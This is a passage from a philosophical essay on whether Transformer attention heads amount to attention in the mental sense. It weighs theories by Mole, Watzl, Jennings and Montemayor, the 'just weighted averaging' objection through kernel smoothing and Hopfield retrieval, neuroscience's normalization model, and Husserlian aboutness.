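Mole uses the term "background set" for the cognitive resources that an agent can, with understanding, bring to bear on a task. In his exact definition, the agent performs the task attentively if and only if none of these resources is busy with something that doesn't serve the task. The resources don't all have to be in use, so someone watching the scenery from a train can be attentive while many of them are idle.

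Running attention heads in parallel on different relations doesn't by itself violate Mole's unison condition, because the condition concerns what the resources are used for. A head that links the parts of a phrase and a head that resolves a pronoun can both help translate the sentence, just as violins and cellos can play different parts of the same piece.

The prompt with a letter and a recipe is a harder case if the instruction is to summarise the letter, because the heads process the recipe too. In a person, it matters what a resource is doing because a resource busy with the recipe is not available for the letter. A head runs separately at every position, so its work on the recipe's tokens takes nothing away from its work on the letter's, and the idea of a busy resource barely applies. The idea applies better at a single position, where any weight on the recipe leaves less for the letter.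 Every permitted token gets some weight, so unison at that position would never be perfect.

Mole can probably accept this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the simplest version of his theory makes full attention rare even for people, and he accepts that consequence. In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Philipp Koralus*, he compares partial attention to a partly qualified job applicant. The requirements for being qualified also determine what it is to be partly qualified, and a model with 2 per cent of its weight on the recipe would fall only slightly short of unison. Koralus, a philosopher with a rival theory, replies by quoting Mole's statement in his book that cases of less than unison "are not cases of attention at all". On a strict reading of that statement, the theory would exclude most human attention as well as the Transformer's.

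A more serious problem is that some systems meet the condition too easily. The 2017 translation model could only translate, so none of its resources could be used for another task. Mole describes something similar in people. A beginner has few resources to bring to a task, so they fall into unison easily, whereas an expert can do the same task while thinking about something else. He regards the ability to do things inattentively as a sophisticated achievement that is rare in children and animals. By this standard, a single-purpose machine would always be attentive, provided that it had a task at all.

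Mole's account therefore depends mostly on the notion of a task, an activity guided by the agent's understanding of it. Looking at a chair is normally a task, but tripping over one is not. To explain understanding, Mole imagines two people who give the same correct proof of Pythagoras's theorem, one of whom has learned it by rote. The rote learner can't use whatever produced the proof to solve other problems, such as finding the distance between two points from their coordinates. How many such problems a thinker must be able to handle to count as understanding depends on its way of life, and Mole sets the requirement low enough for infants and animals to have tasks.

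Language models handle many variations of this kind, which is some evidence of understanding. It isn't conclusive, because training on each variation separately could have produced the same answers, and Mole requires all the answers to come from the same cognitive basis. Whether they do is hard to check in people but easier in models, where researchers can disable the components behind one answer and see whether the others get worse.

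Mole's definition of a cognitive process also requires the process to operate on a representation and thereby make its content available for the agent to believe, remember or wonder about. An attention head that tracks pronouns would qualify only if it made content available to the model as a whole in this way. The head has no understanding that could guide it, and only the model generating the text lasts long enough to have a task such as summarising a letter.

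Sebastian Watzl, in a review also titled *Attention is Cognitive Unison*, objects that Mole leaves out involuntary attention. When your mind drifts to a sound at the window, you aren't doing anything attentively, yet the sound has much of your attention. Watzl concludes that Mole may have explained what it is to do something attentively without explaining attention. To keep part of Mole's idea, he suggests that attending could be something a subject does, and that the way its neural processes run makes this possible. On that view, researchers could learn something about how a model would attend, if it is a subject at all, by measuring how far its heads serve a single task.

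### Watzl's priority structure

Watzl's own theory starts from the mind's contents at a given moment. In The Brains Blog's *Structures of the Mind*, his examples include seeing the words on a page, hearing music and wanting another coffee. He compares these to stories in a newspaper, whose layout puts some on the front page and others at the back. On this theory, attention is the activity of arranging the mind's contents in a similar way and keeping them arranged, not a further item among them. On OUPblog, Watzl describes it as the activity "through which an agent unifies her mental life".

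In The Brains Blog's *Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom*, Watzl rejects the idea that attention exists to protect a limited brain from too much information. If it did, earthworms would need more attention than we do, but in his view they have none and react to the same stimulus in the same way. Bumblebees do have attention, since they discriminate the colours of flowers more finely when they expect a large reward of nectar and less finely when a spider is lurking. A mind with access to all of Google's servers would need attention even more, because it would have more to put in order. On this account, the Transformer's ability to score every token in parallel does not count against its having attention.

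Watzl's basic relation is "has at least as much priority as", which allows for ties. One row of attention weights, such as the 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 of the three-token example, gives an ordering of this form, but so does a list of people's heights, so the form alone is little evidence that the weights are attention. What the relation orders and what the ordering does matter much more.

In Watzl's theory, attention orders a subject's mental states, such as seeing a word or worrying about a bill. Attention weights instead order positions in a sequence, and it is an open question whether the vectors at those positions are about anything, let alone whether they are mental states. The weights also don't reliably rank tokens by how much they contribute to the output. If the third token's value were (100, 100) instead of (1, 1), the same weights would produce an output of (9.67, 9.24) instead of about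 (0.76, 0.33), and nearly all of it would come from the token with the lowest weight.

There are also far too many orderings. The original Transformer's encoder had 48 heads, so a ten-token sentence produced 480 rows of weights, and a token can have the highest weight in one row and the lowest in another. Watzl considers a similar possibility for people in his replies to comments on *Structures of the Mind*. He accepts that several things can share top priority, as when someone tracks several moving objects at once, but thinks that separate, unconnected systems of priority would threaten the integration that attention is supposed to achieve. He thinks a creature could in principle have such systems but sees no evidence that people do.

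Each layer combines its heads' outputs and passes the result on, but this is not enough to make the heads a single system by Watzl's test. The test requires that steps of relative priority connect every element to every other, and a standard layer does not compare the top token in one head with the top token in another. A weight of 0.6 can also reflect quite different kinds of relevance in two heads. Averaging the heads' weights would give one ranking, but the model never uses that ranking.

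DeepSeek's sparse design comes closer in this respect, because all the heads in a layer share the indexer's ranking. But the indexer is a filter, and Watzl insists that prioritising is not filtering, since what is in the background matters for attention as much as what is in front. On this point the soft weighting of the standard design fits his theory better, although the sparse design is a better fit for the resource theory.

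Watzl also says that attention coordinates parts of the mind "without changing their internal character". An attention head fits this description poorly because it blends its inputs together. The best match is a model generating text, which keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens unchanged and weights them differently as it produces each new token. This is a little like a reader who shifts attention from the text to the colour of the window while still seeing both. But a set of attention weights is at most a fragment of the structure Watzl describes.

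Prioritising also needs something to drive it. Watzl compares attention to swimming in a strong current, with salient things in the surroundings pushing it one way and the subject's goals and desires pushing it another. A model receives its instructions and its distractions through the same prompt. This alone doesn't show that it lacks attention, since volunteers in an experiment also get their instructions from outside. But volunteers form an intention to follow them, and the bee expects nectar. A model would need some internal state that plays a similar role.

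Watzl's theory is hard to apply to machines partly because he thinks that priority can't be defined in other terms and that attention is a basic feature of the mind. He expects sub-personal processing to mirror the subject's priorities, but someone who finds a suitable ranking in a network has no rule for deciding whether it mirrors a subject's priorities.

Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, draw on Mole and Watzl for AI research and take them to agree that attention is "a dynamic prioritization regime rather than a static filter". Engineers could build a system to meet this definition, but a network router that keeps revising which traffic goes first would also meet it. The definition omits Mole's requirement of an agent's understanding and Watzl's requirement of a subject's mental states, which are the parts of the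 theories that are hard for a machine to satisfy.

### Direction by the subject

Carolyn Dicey Jennings holds that attention is the subject directing its own mind. On this view, good performance is weak evidence of attention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jennings suggests that some highly engaged expert performance may be a counterexample to Watzl's claim that every conscious creature attends. She and Bence Nanay also argue that some actions, such as jumping at a surprise, are triggered directly by the stimulus, without selection among alternatives.

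A language model's fluent summary could be like the expert's performance, with good selections throughout and nobody directing them. Better evidence of direction would come from cases of conflict, in which the model overrides something in the prompt that usually dominates its answers. Even then, a sceptic could say that one set of components had merely outweighed another. Jennings's view requires a difference between a whole that directs its parts and a whole that just consists of them, and nothing in the equation for the attention operation corresponds to this difference.

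Carlos Montemayor connects attention with agency through reasoning. Paul Boghossian holds that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, which is part of why we hold people responsible for reasoning badly. In *Inferential Integrity and Attention*, Montemayor (2019) uses attention to explain how a thinker appreciates this support. On his account, attention reliably, and not by luck, selects the relevant information and excludes the rest. He argues that this explains how a conclusion is based on its premises, why an inference can be good or bad, and why the thinker is responsible for it.

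Experimenters can measure a model's reliability, for instance by adding irrelevant premises to a problem and checking whether the answer changes. Responsibility is harder to test for. In his later book *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Montemayor ties the kind of attention that would matter in machines to needs, and argues that aligning their values with ours depends on attention routines that satisfy similar needs. A model can be very good at ignoring irrelevant premises and have no needs, so success on the experiment would meet only part of his standard.

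### The circularity argument

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager deny that a model's attention can be evidence that it reasons. Their article responds to Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argue that language models do not think because they would be irrational if they did. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a thinker can be irrational, since bad inferences are still inferences. They conclude that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by association, as when the thought of Paris brings up the thought of France.

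They test whether a mental transition is associative by asking what can change it. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, will feel sick at the smell of it, even after learning that the real cause was poison. Only two things break an association directly: extinction, in which the two items repeatedly occur apart, and counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value to the association. An inference, by contrast, should respond to reasons.

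Gottlieb and colleagues then discuss ways of changing a language model. They classify further training on text as extinction. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" stops doing so after training on enough text in which the words don't occur together. They classify training on human ratings as counterconditioning, because low scores discourage a response. Changing the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more or less random, doesn't act on any particular transition between tokens.

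The remaining case is chatting, which they admit is the hard one. A model given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7 can work out that 4 goes with 9, and they grant that this does not look much like associative learning. They consider two ways a chat could rationally change a model's thinking. It could give the model a reason or redirect the model's attention.

On the second option, they rely on a condition from Susanna Siegel's *The Rationality of Perception* (2017). As they describe it, attention can be rationally assessed if and only if the conclusion of an inference controls it. Suppose a recruiter concludes from a prejudiced belief that certain details of a CV matter most, and therefore looks only at those. The recruiter's attention is irrational. Turning towards a gunshot is neither rational nor irrational. A model's attention therefore can't be used as evidence that the model makes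 inferences, because one must already know that it does before counting its attention as the rational kind.

This is a good objection to anyone who infers directly from the attention operation that a model reasons, but it doesn't show that models don't attend. Siegel's condition separates attention that we can assess as rational from attention that we can't. The person who hears the gunshot is attending even though they don't meet the condition, so a model could also fail it completely and still attend.

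The charge of circularity also holds only if there is no other evidence of inference, and Gottlieb and colleagues discuss a possible source of such evidence. On one theory, an inference is a transition between thoughts that happens because of their structure, under a rule built into the system. They accept that looking inside models could in principle show whether they have representations with the necessary structure. If researchers identified an inference this way in a model's early layers, and then found that its result determined where later heads put their weight, the model would meet Siegel's condition without anyone having assumed it. Gottlieb and colleagues cite work suggesting that Transformers lack the required structure, but that is an empirical reason for doubt, separate from the charge of circularity.

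Montemayor explains inference by attention, so if he is right, showing that a model attends could help to show that it infers. But one would first have to show that the model attends in his sense, and having a component called "attention" is not enough to show that. Siegel and Montemayor could both be right about people, because a conclusion that someone reaches now can direct what they look at next, and what they find can support another inference.

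Gottlieb and colleagues reject the other option, that a chat gives the model a reason. They argue that a consideration can move someone to act only if that person believes it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are encoded in its learned parameters, or "weights", which a chat does not change. On their view, telling a model that Baltimore is not in Texas therefore cannot give it a new belief, or a reason on which it could act.

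The premise is weaker than the rest of the argument. At the start of the article, Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgements as thoughts alongside standing beliefs. A driver brakes because she sees a red light, whether or not she forms a lasting memory of it. A model might similarly make a judgement about Baltimore that exists only in the vectors it computes during the conversation. Those vectors change constantly while the learned parameters stay the same, much as a chess program tracks the current position without changing its code.

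Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that a belief has to last, but the stored keys and values last for the rest of the conversation and can shape every later answer about Baltimore. Whether this is long enough depends on whose belief it is. The underlying model serves millions of conversations, so a fact stored in one of them is hardly its belief. But if the thinker is the model as it runs on this conversation, the fact lasts as long as the thinker does. Gottlieb and colleagues mention this distinction in a footnote and hope that it doesn't matter, but it matters a great deal for this premise.

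Frozen parameters are even less of an obstacle to attention itself. Watzl argues that attention is useful because it changes behaviour in the moment without changing the organism's set-up, beliefs or desires. A system that can respond differently only after retraining would be closer to his earthworm. A model that shifts its priorities while its parameters stay fixed has at least this feature of attention, even if Gottlieb and colleagues are right that it gains no beliefs.

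### Whether there can be attention without an attender

It is only partly fair to complain that all these theories assume a human-like subject and so exclude machines from the start. Mole deliberately includes infants and animals, and Watzl includes bumblebees, so neither requires language or self-reflection. The theories also don't clearly require awareness of what one is attending to. A commenter in the symposium on Koralus describes experiments in which hidden cues direct people's attention to certain places on a screen. The participants know that their task is to report the orientation of lines, but not that they are processing some lines differently from others.

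The usual reply is that attention without an attender is only a metaphor. This gets some support from John Locke, who treated attention as a way of thinking, much as limping is a way of walking. If he is right, there can't be attention without a thinker, just as there can't be a limp without a walker. But some activities don't need a subject. A stomach digests food whether or not we regard the animal as one. The reply assumes that attention is more like limping than digestion, which defenders of a purely functional definition deny, so it restates the disagreement without resolving it.

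Still, our everyday practices give us a good reason to side with Locke. We explain what people do by what they attend to, we ask for their attention, and we blame them when they don't give it. We direct these practices at people, not at their visual systems. A theory that attributed attention to any part that selects could still use the word "attention", but it would have to explain these practices in some other way. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that the Transformer "does not possess inherent cognitive states", though they don't argue for this claim.

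If attention needs an attender, whether a single head's weights are attentional depends on the system around the head and cannot be determined by examining the head alone. The weights on a brain's priority map are literally attentional because they help a person or an animal to attend. A head's weights would be attentional in the same sense if the generating model were a subject and the head helped it to attend. If the model were not a subject, the same weights would be attentional in name only.

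The requirement that attention have a subject need not mean identifying the subject first. Watzl is inclined to think that a state belongs to a subject partly because it falls within a single net of priorities. If so, evidence that a model orders all its current states in one such net would also be some evidence that there is a subject. That evidence would not be enough, because the states in the net must already be mental. The net would also have to hold together from one pass to the next, which again raises the question of whether stored keys and values unite successive passes into one thing. Jonathan Birch disagrees with Beckmann and Butlin on that question.

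## The argument that it is only weighted averaging

Some sceptics think they can answer the question without deciding who attends. They point to the equation for the attention operation and argue as follows:

1. A weighted average fully describes the attention operation.
2. Weighted averages are not mental.
3. Therefore, the attention operation is not mental attention.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't need a theory of attention. A student's final grade and a consumer price index are both weighted averages, and nobody thinks either attends to anything.

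The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023), in the online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, describes the name "attention" as "at best a joke". He considers it a case of what Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming parts of a program after the mental abilities researchers hope they have. Shalizi warns that these working notes probably contain errors, but he adds two reasons to the argument that the operation is only weighted averaging. The operation gives some weight to every available vector, whereas human attention is selective. It also depends only on how similar one vector is to another, while what people attend to depends on their current state.

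### Kernel smoothing

There is very good mathematical support for describing the operation as a weighted average. Suppose you know the output of some function at a few inputs and want to estimate it at a new one. In 1964, Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed averaging the known outputs, with more weight on those whose inputs resemble the new input. A function K, the kernel, measures the resemblance. The estimate at a new input x is

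Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x)

where the xᵢ are the known inputs and the yᵢ are their outputs. *Queries, Keys, and Values*, another chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, has a small example. The known outputs are 10 at input 2 and 20 at input 5, and the new input is 4. If the kernel is the exponential of minus the squared distance, the resemblances are e⁻⁴ and e⁻¹, or about 0.02 and 0.37. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.05 and 0.95, so the estimate is about 19.5.

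Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, showed that the attention operation has exactly this form. The keys take the place of the known inputs, the values take the place of the known outputs, and the query takes the place of the new input. The kernel is

K(query, key) = exp(query · key / √d_k)

With this kernel, the Nadaraya–Watson formula becomes the softmax formula, and the causal mask determines which inputs enter the sum. An attention head is therefore a kernel smoother. Shalizi adds that using several heads amounts to smoothing with several kernels and taking a linear combination of the results.

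The equivalence also makes the usual mental vocabulary, in which a query is what a token is looking for and a key is what it offers, less convincing. Shalizi points out that training does not determine queries or keys uniquely. If you flip the sign of the first number in every query and every key, all the dot products stay the same, and so do the attention weights. Tsai and colleagues also tried symmetric kernels, which score token A against token B exactly as they score B against A. These performed about as well as the usual kernel in translation and text prediction, so a model does not need much of a distinction between what a token is looking for and what it offers.

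Having queries, keys and values is not enough for attention, because linear regression would then count as attention too. Goulet Coulombe (2025), in *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*, shows that the standard method of fitting a straight line to data can be written in this form. Its prediction for a new case is a weighted sum of the outcomes of past cases, and the weights depend on how the new case relates to each of them. Unlike attention weights, these weights can be negative.

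But knowing that a head is a kernel smoother reveals very little about what it treats as similar. Classical smoothing uses a fixed measure of distance, whereas a head learns its kernel and applies it to vectors that earlier layers have changed. Mathematicians normally require kernels to be symmetric and positive semi-definite, but *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) shows that attention can learn kernels that are neither. In a trained head, being similar to the query could mean being the subject of a particular verb or containing the answer to a question.

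This partly answers Shalizi's objection that the operation ignores the system's current state. The objection is correct for the first layer, where the tokens' vectors have not yet mixed, so each score depends only on two tokens and their positions. If a prompt contains a letter and a recipe, an instruction elsewhere in the prompt cannot change which of two words a first-layer head weights more heavily for a given token. In later layers, the query may already reflect the instruction, so a word's similarity to the query can depend partly on its relevance to the task.

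The objection about selectivity is weaker. In the three-token example, the scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave the best match only 67 per cent of the weight. If all the scores were ten times larger, the best match would get 99.995 per cent, which is clearly selective. Human attention doesn't exclude everything else either, since some of Moray's listeners noticed their own name in the voice they were ignoring.

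### Retrieval from an associative memory

Another equivalence suggests that "averaging" is too narrow a description. An associative memory restores a stored pattern from an incomplete or noisy version of it, much as a few notes can bring back a whole tune. John Hopfield described a network that does this in 1982, using patterns made of binary values. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version for patterns made of ordinary numbers. It starts from a cue, ξ, and changes it to lower a quantity called the energy:

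E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ · ξ) + ½ ξ · ξ + constant

The xᵢ are the stored patterns, and β controls how sharply the network distinguishes between them. The logarithmic term lowers the energy when the cue matches a stored pattern well, and the term ½ ξ · ξ stops the cue from growing without limit. The network lowers the energy by repeatedly applying the rule

ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀ ξ)

where X is the matrix whose columns are the stored patterns. Suppose the stored patterns are a head's keys, the cue is its query and β is 1/√d_k. One step of the rule then uses exactly the head's attention weights, and a further matrix turns the result into the head's output. The match is not quite perfect, because the memory version derives the values from the keys, while a Transformer computes them separately.

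Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the number of patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with the length of the vectors, and that one step retrieves a pattern almost exactly if it differs enough from the others. The keys in the three-token example don't meet this condition. The query there is identical to the first key, (1, 1, 1, 1), but one step turns it into about (1, 0.82, 0.67, 0.67), because the second key is too similar to the first. More steps would move it even further from the first key, and the weights would settle at about 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. If β were ten times larger, one step would return the first key almost exactly.

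The network can converge to a single pattern, an average of several similar patterns, or an average of all the patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues find that heads in a Transformer's first layers mostly average over all of them, while heads in higher layers mostly average over smaller groups.

This result proves that picking out one item and averaging many are different settings of the same formula, but not that a head remembers anything the way a person does. A Hopfield network can repeat its update until its state stops changing, whereas a head applies the update once and passes the result on.

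The result is still awkward for the view that weighted averages are never mental. Recalling a tune is a mental process, so anyone who holds this view must also hold that no brain recalls tunes by a rule like this one. That is a claim about brains, and the formula provides no evidence for it. The same formula can describe a statistical estimate, a memory and an attention head, so they must differ in what the inputs are and how the rest of the system uses the output.

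### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of argument the "Redescription Fallacy". The fallacy is to argue that a system can't have some cognitive capacity merely because what it does can also be described in less abstract terms, such as "linear algebra" or "next-token prediction". They compare it to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that brains can't think because their activity is a collection of neurons firing.

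The argument goes wrong in its premise that weighted averages are not mental. This could mean that being a weighted average isn't enough to make something mental, or that no weighted average is ever part of a mental process. Examples such as grades and price indices support only the first, weaker claim, but the conclusion depends on the second. Similarly, a signature on a contract is a line of ink, and most lines of ink don't commit anyone to anything, but it doesn't follow that the signature doesn't. Even a complete chemical analysis of the ink would not support that inference.

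The stronger claim is also far from obvious. Gottlieb and colleagues describe Buckner's theory of inference, on which the simplest inferences are judgements that the present situation resembles past ones. His example is lions that have learned they can attack a giraffe without being kicked when it is stuck in a sandy riverbed. Judging a new case by its similarity to past cases is close to what a kernel smoother does. Buckner's theory may be wrong, but pointing out that it involves weighting by similarity does not refute it.

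Millière and Buckner accept an argument from a low-level description if it comes with evidence that a system of that kind can't have the capacity in question. Shalizi gives an example from outside the debate about attention. A language model with a fixed maximum context is a finite-order Markov model, which means that its predictions depend only on the last k tokens. Such a model can't always predict a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s come in runs of even length. Predicting the sequence only requires remembering whether the current run is odd or even so far, but if the run is longer than k, the model's context contains only 1s and doesn't show which it is. "It's just a Markov model" is a real argument here because there is a proof that such models have this limit.

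A similar argument about attention would have to identify something that attention requires and a weighted average can't do. Such an argument applies to first-layer heads if attention requires that instructions can change priorities. For heads in general, the clearest limit is that the output always lies between the values that go into it, so a head can't subtract one token's content from another's. But attention is supposed to select contents, not calculate with them, so this limit is hardly a reason to deny that a head attends.

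In the second part of their work, Millière and Buckner note that one could write an entire language model as a single enormous function. This description would be complete, but it would not explain why the model behaves as it does in a particular context. To explain that, researchers have to find the parts responsible and see how changing them affects the model's behavior.

The charge of fallacy is correct, but it only removes a bad argument against attention and provides none for it. The same reply could defend the view that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. Saying that the thermostat is just a bending strip of metal doesn't strictly prove that it has no desires, but nobody needs such a proof to doubt that it has any. Millière and Buckner allow for this kind of doubt. They suggest treating the sceptical view that language models merely look up memorised answers as a null hypothesis,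 to keep until the evidence refutes it. They compare this to Morgan's Canon, the rule in animal psychology of preferring simpler explanations of behaviour.

### Division in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists also describe biological attention with simple arithmetic. Their models build on normalization, which means dividing a neuron's activity by the pooled activity of many neurons. Researchers introduced it in the early 1990s to explain why visual neurons respond less to a preferred stimulus when other stimuli appear with it. Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, added a factor for attention:

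R = A · E / (S + σ)

E, the stimulus drive, is how strongly the stimulus by itself would excite the neuron. A, the attention field, is 1 for most neurons and higher for those that respond to the attended place or feature. S is the average of A · E over a broad pool of neurons, and σ is a constant. A threshold then converts R into a firing rate.

For example, suppose there are two neurons, each responding to its own stimulus with a drive of 10, and σ is 2. Without attention, each response is 10/(10 + 2), or about 0.83. If the animal attends to the first stimulus and the first neuron's gain rises to 3, its response becomes 30/(20 + 2), or about 1.36. The second neuron's response falls to 10/22, or about 0.45, although its own gain is still 1.

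Reynolds and Heeger's model reconciles experiments that seemed to conflict. In 2000, Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone found that attention increased the firing of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex mainly at low and intermediate contrast, with only modest effects at high contrast. In 2006, Williford and Maunsell found an increase of about 80 per cent at low contrast and about 20 per cent at the highest. Reynolds and Heeger reproduced both patterns with the same equation, mainly by changing the sizes of the stimulus and the attended region. Because they adjusted the parameters to resemble the data, this shows that the model can fit both findings, not that it predicted them. Later studies also use the model. *hMT+ activity predicts the effect of spatial attention on surround suppression*, for example, applies it to brain imaging as well as behaviour.

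The equation consists of multiplication, addition and division. If that were enough to rule out attention, monkeys would not attend either.

Softmax fits the same pattern if one imagines splitting each score into two parts, a match in content, c, and a bonus for relevance to the task, b. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so each attention weight is

exp(b) · exp(c) / Σ exp(b) · exp(c)

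where the sum covers all permitted tokens. In the three-token example, a bonus of 1 for the second token would raise its weight from 0.24 to 0.47. The other two weights would fall from 0.67 to 0.47 and from 0.09 to 0.06, although their own scores would not change. This is the same effect as in the two neurons.

| Part of the equation | Normalization model | Attention operation |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | How strongly the stimulus excites the neuron | exp(c), from the match in content |
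| Gain | The attention field, a separate input | exp(b), if the score contains such a part |
| Divisor | Average over a pool of neurons, plus σ | Sum over all permitted tokens, with no constant |
| Output | A separate response for each neuron | One mixture of all the values |

The pool can be weighted unequally, as in the model in *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround*, where stimuli at different locations contribute different amounts of suppression. Softmax adds up the exponentials without weighting them.

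The missing constant matters when nothing is relevant. If all the stimuli are faint, σ makes up most of the divisor and every response is weak, which reflects how little there is to see. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the attention weights can't show that nothing is worth retrieving. Three tokens that all match the query equally badly get a third of the weight each, just as they would if they all matched it perfectly.

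The most important difference is where the gain comes from. Reynolds and Heeger set the attention field to match what the monkey was attending to, rather than calculating it from the stimulus, and they assume that the signal arrives as feedback from higher areas of the cortex. Lindsay reports that one likely source is the frontal eye field, an area that helps control eye movements. Stimulating it too weakly to move the eyes produces effects similar to those of attention. *Deconstructing Interocular Suppression* uses separate gain factors for goal-driven and stimulus-driven attention.

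An attention head has no separate input for gain. It computes a single score from a query and a key, and the formula does not separate a task-related part from the rest. Within one pass, information travels only from lower layers to higher ones. The top layer's results reach the lower layers only in the next pass, through the token the model has just produced. This channel is much narrower than the feedback Reynolds and Heeger assume, though a series of passes could still use it.

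This difference also limits the comparison with monkeys. *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* describes normalization as a computation that occurs in very different animals and at many stages of sensory processing. If A is 1 everywhere, the division still takes place, but the equation no longer describes any effect of attention. Reynolds and Heeger suggest that evolution may have made use of existing normalization circuits. They call their model computational, not mechanistic. It describes what attention does to neurons but doesn't explain what directs attention. The closest biological counterpart of softmax is therefore normalization, which brains perform whether or not they are attending, so the monkey research shows that simple arithmetic can be part of attention but not that it is attention by itself.

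### What "only" can mean

The claim that the operation is "only" weighted averaging could mean that nothing else is present, or that nobody has shown anything else.

The claim that attention is only weighted averaging is true of the calculation in a single head, if "only" means that nothing else is present. But whether the head's weights are part of an act of attention also depends on the system around the head. The claim is false of one pass through the network, because the feed-forward networks transform vectors in ways that no averaging of tokens could, and later queries depend on the results. It is also false of the model as it generates text, because the model chooses tokens and reuses its stored keys and values. One can call that whole process a Markov model, but the label describes almost none of the structure that training has produced inside it.

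Shalizi's notebook includes both the reaction "It's just kernel smoothing" and the more astonished "You can do that with just kernel smoothing!?!" Researchers worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything like the results of today's language models. This suggests that much depends on which kernels a model learns and how its layers combine them.

The claim is much easier to defend if it means that nobody has shown that Transformers do more than weighted averaging. A least-squares regression also has queries, keys and values, so their presence in a Transformer is no evidence of attention. In monkeys, researchers can point to a cue, a change in behaviour and areas of the brain that probably supply the gain. To show that a language model attends, they would need comparable evidence, from studies of trained models, about what directs its weights. Until then, a sceptic can reasonably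 withhold belief, but cannot conclude from the equation alone that the model does not attend.

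## Whether attention weights are about anything

People always attend to something. Mitchell's *The Phenomenal Contribution of Attention* gives the example of a concertgoer who follows the strings in a passage of Mahler and then follows the harps when the orchestra plays it again, and adds that "one cannot attend per se". A Transformer also gives one token more weight than another, but a spotlight can give one actor more light than another without being about either of them. If Transformers attend, something in them has to be about something, and it isn't obvious that the attention weights are.

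### Attention as a change in something already directed

In 1874 Franz Brentano revived a medieval term, "intentional", for the way mental states have objects. Anyone who believes or fears must believe or fear something. The object doesn't have to exist, since a child can hope to meet Father Christmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Brentano's definition of mental phenomena as those that "contain an object intentionally within themselves", and his claim that no physical phenomenon does.

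Taken literally, Brentano's claim about the physical implies that neither the weights in a computer nor brain activity can be about anything, because both are physical. Naturalistic theories, by contrast, are attempts to explain aboutness through physical processes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) concentrates on these theories. If aboutness were a basic feature of the world, or depended on conscious experience, it would be difficult to say whether an AI system could have it.

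Brentano's student Edmund Husserl explained how attention fits into this account. *Logical Investigations* (Husserl, 1900) describes attention as a function that "prefers certain objects of consciousness", and *Ideas I* (1913) calls it a fundamental type of intentional modification. *The Husserlian Doctrine about the Modalities of Attention* (Morujão, 2022) gives the example of looking at a tree. Attention can move from the whole tree to one part while the tree still appears in the same orientation and with the same features. It can move in the same way over a remembered or imagined tree. According to *Husserl on the Fundamentals and Modes of Attention* (Gross, 2020), an object must first be given, and attention then changes how the person is conscious of it.

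Gross also cites a lecture passage that doesn't quite fit, in which Husserl allows for "a merely attentional beholding, without any intention". Gross takes this to mean attention with no definite object, although something must still be given to perception. In the same sentence, Husserl mentions beholding without taking a position, so he may only have meant looking at something without judging it. On either reading, attention works on a consciousness that is already there.

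An attention weight multiplies a value. On Husserl's account, this could be attention only if the value belonged to a state that was already about something. If it didn't, multiplying the value would not make the state about anything.

### What a pronoun's weight could be directed at

In the sentence "Darwin wrote to Wallace because he wanted advice", an attention head at the word "he" might give a weight of 0.7 to "Darwin", 0.2 to "Wallace" and 0.1 to all the other tokens together. Researchers often describe such heads in terms of reference. For example, Millière and Buckner (2026) say in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that attention lets a model infer that "it" refers to "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". The weight of 0.7 could be directed at a position in the text, at the vector stored there, or at Charles Darwin.

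The most literal answer is that a weight is about a position, because each weight belongs to one cell in a table, such as the cell in the row for "he" and the column for "Darwin". But if someone adds "Yesterday" to the start of the sentence, "Darwin" moves along by one position, and in a head that tracks pronouns, the weight moves with it. The position can be used to find the word in the sentence, but it doesn't identify the word.

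An attention head works directly with the vector at each token, since it weights a value computed from that vector. But earlier heads move information between tokens, so by a middle layer the vector at "Wallace" in "Darwin wrote to Wallace" may include information from the preceding words. A head could then retrieve something about Darwin by giving most of its weight to "Wallace".

Husserl would reject the vector as an object of attention in any case. He criticised what he called the Lockean prejudice that we can attend directly only to contents of our own minds. He argued that when we judge something about a horse, we are judging the horse and not our sensations of the moment. A geometer proving a theorem looks at a triangle drawn in ink, but the theorem is not about the ink lines, which are not really straight. Morujão cites a similar passage on reading, where we see black lines on white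 paper but are interested in what they mean. Someone can attend to the marks, or to the way a tree appears and not to the tree, but this takes a change of attitude. By analogy, if a model attended to something when it read the sentence, it would normally attend to Darwin and not to 64 numbers computed at his name.

Darwin himself is the hardest of the three to defend as what a weight is about, because the head is connected to him only through the vector. Thoughts can also be about things that don't exist, whereas a weight relates two positions that must both exist. In the sentence "Holmes wrote to Watson because he wanted advice", the weight on "Holmes" could still be 0.7. It would connect two real tokens even though there is no Holmes, so if anything in the model is about Holmes, the weight isn't what makes it so.

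A better candidate is that the weight might represent a relation between two words, such as "he" and "Darwin" referring to the same man. That relation would be a fact about the text and would not involve a person. Determining whether a weight represents even this requires a theory of representation.

### Information

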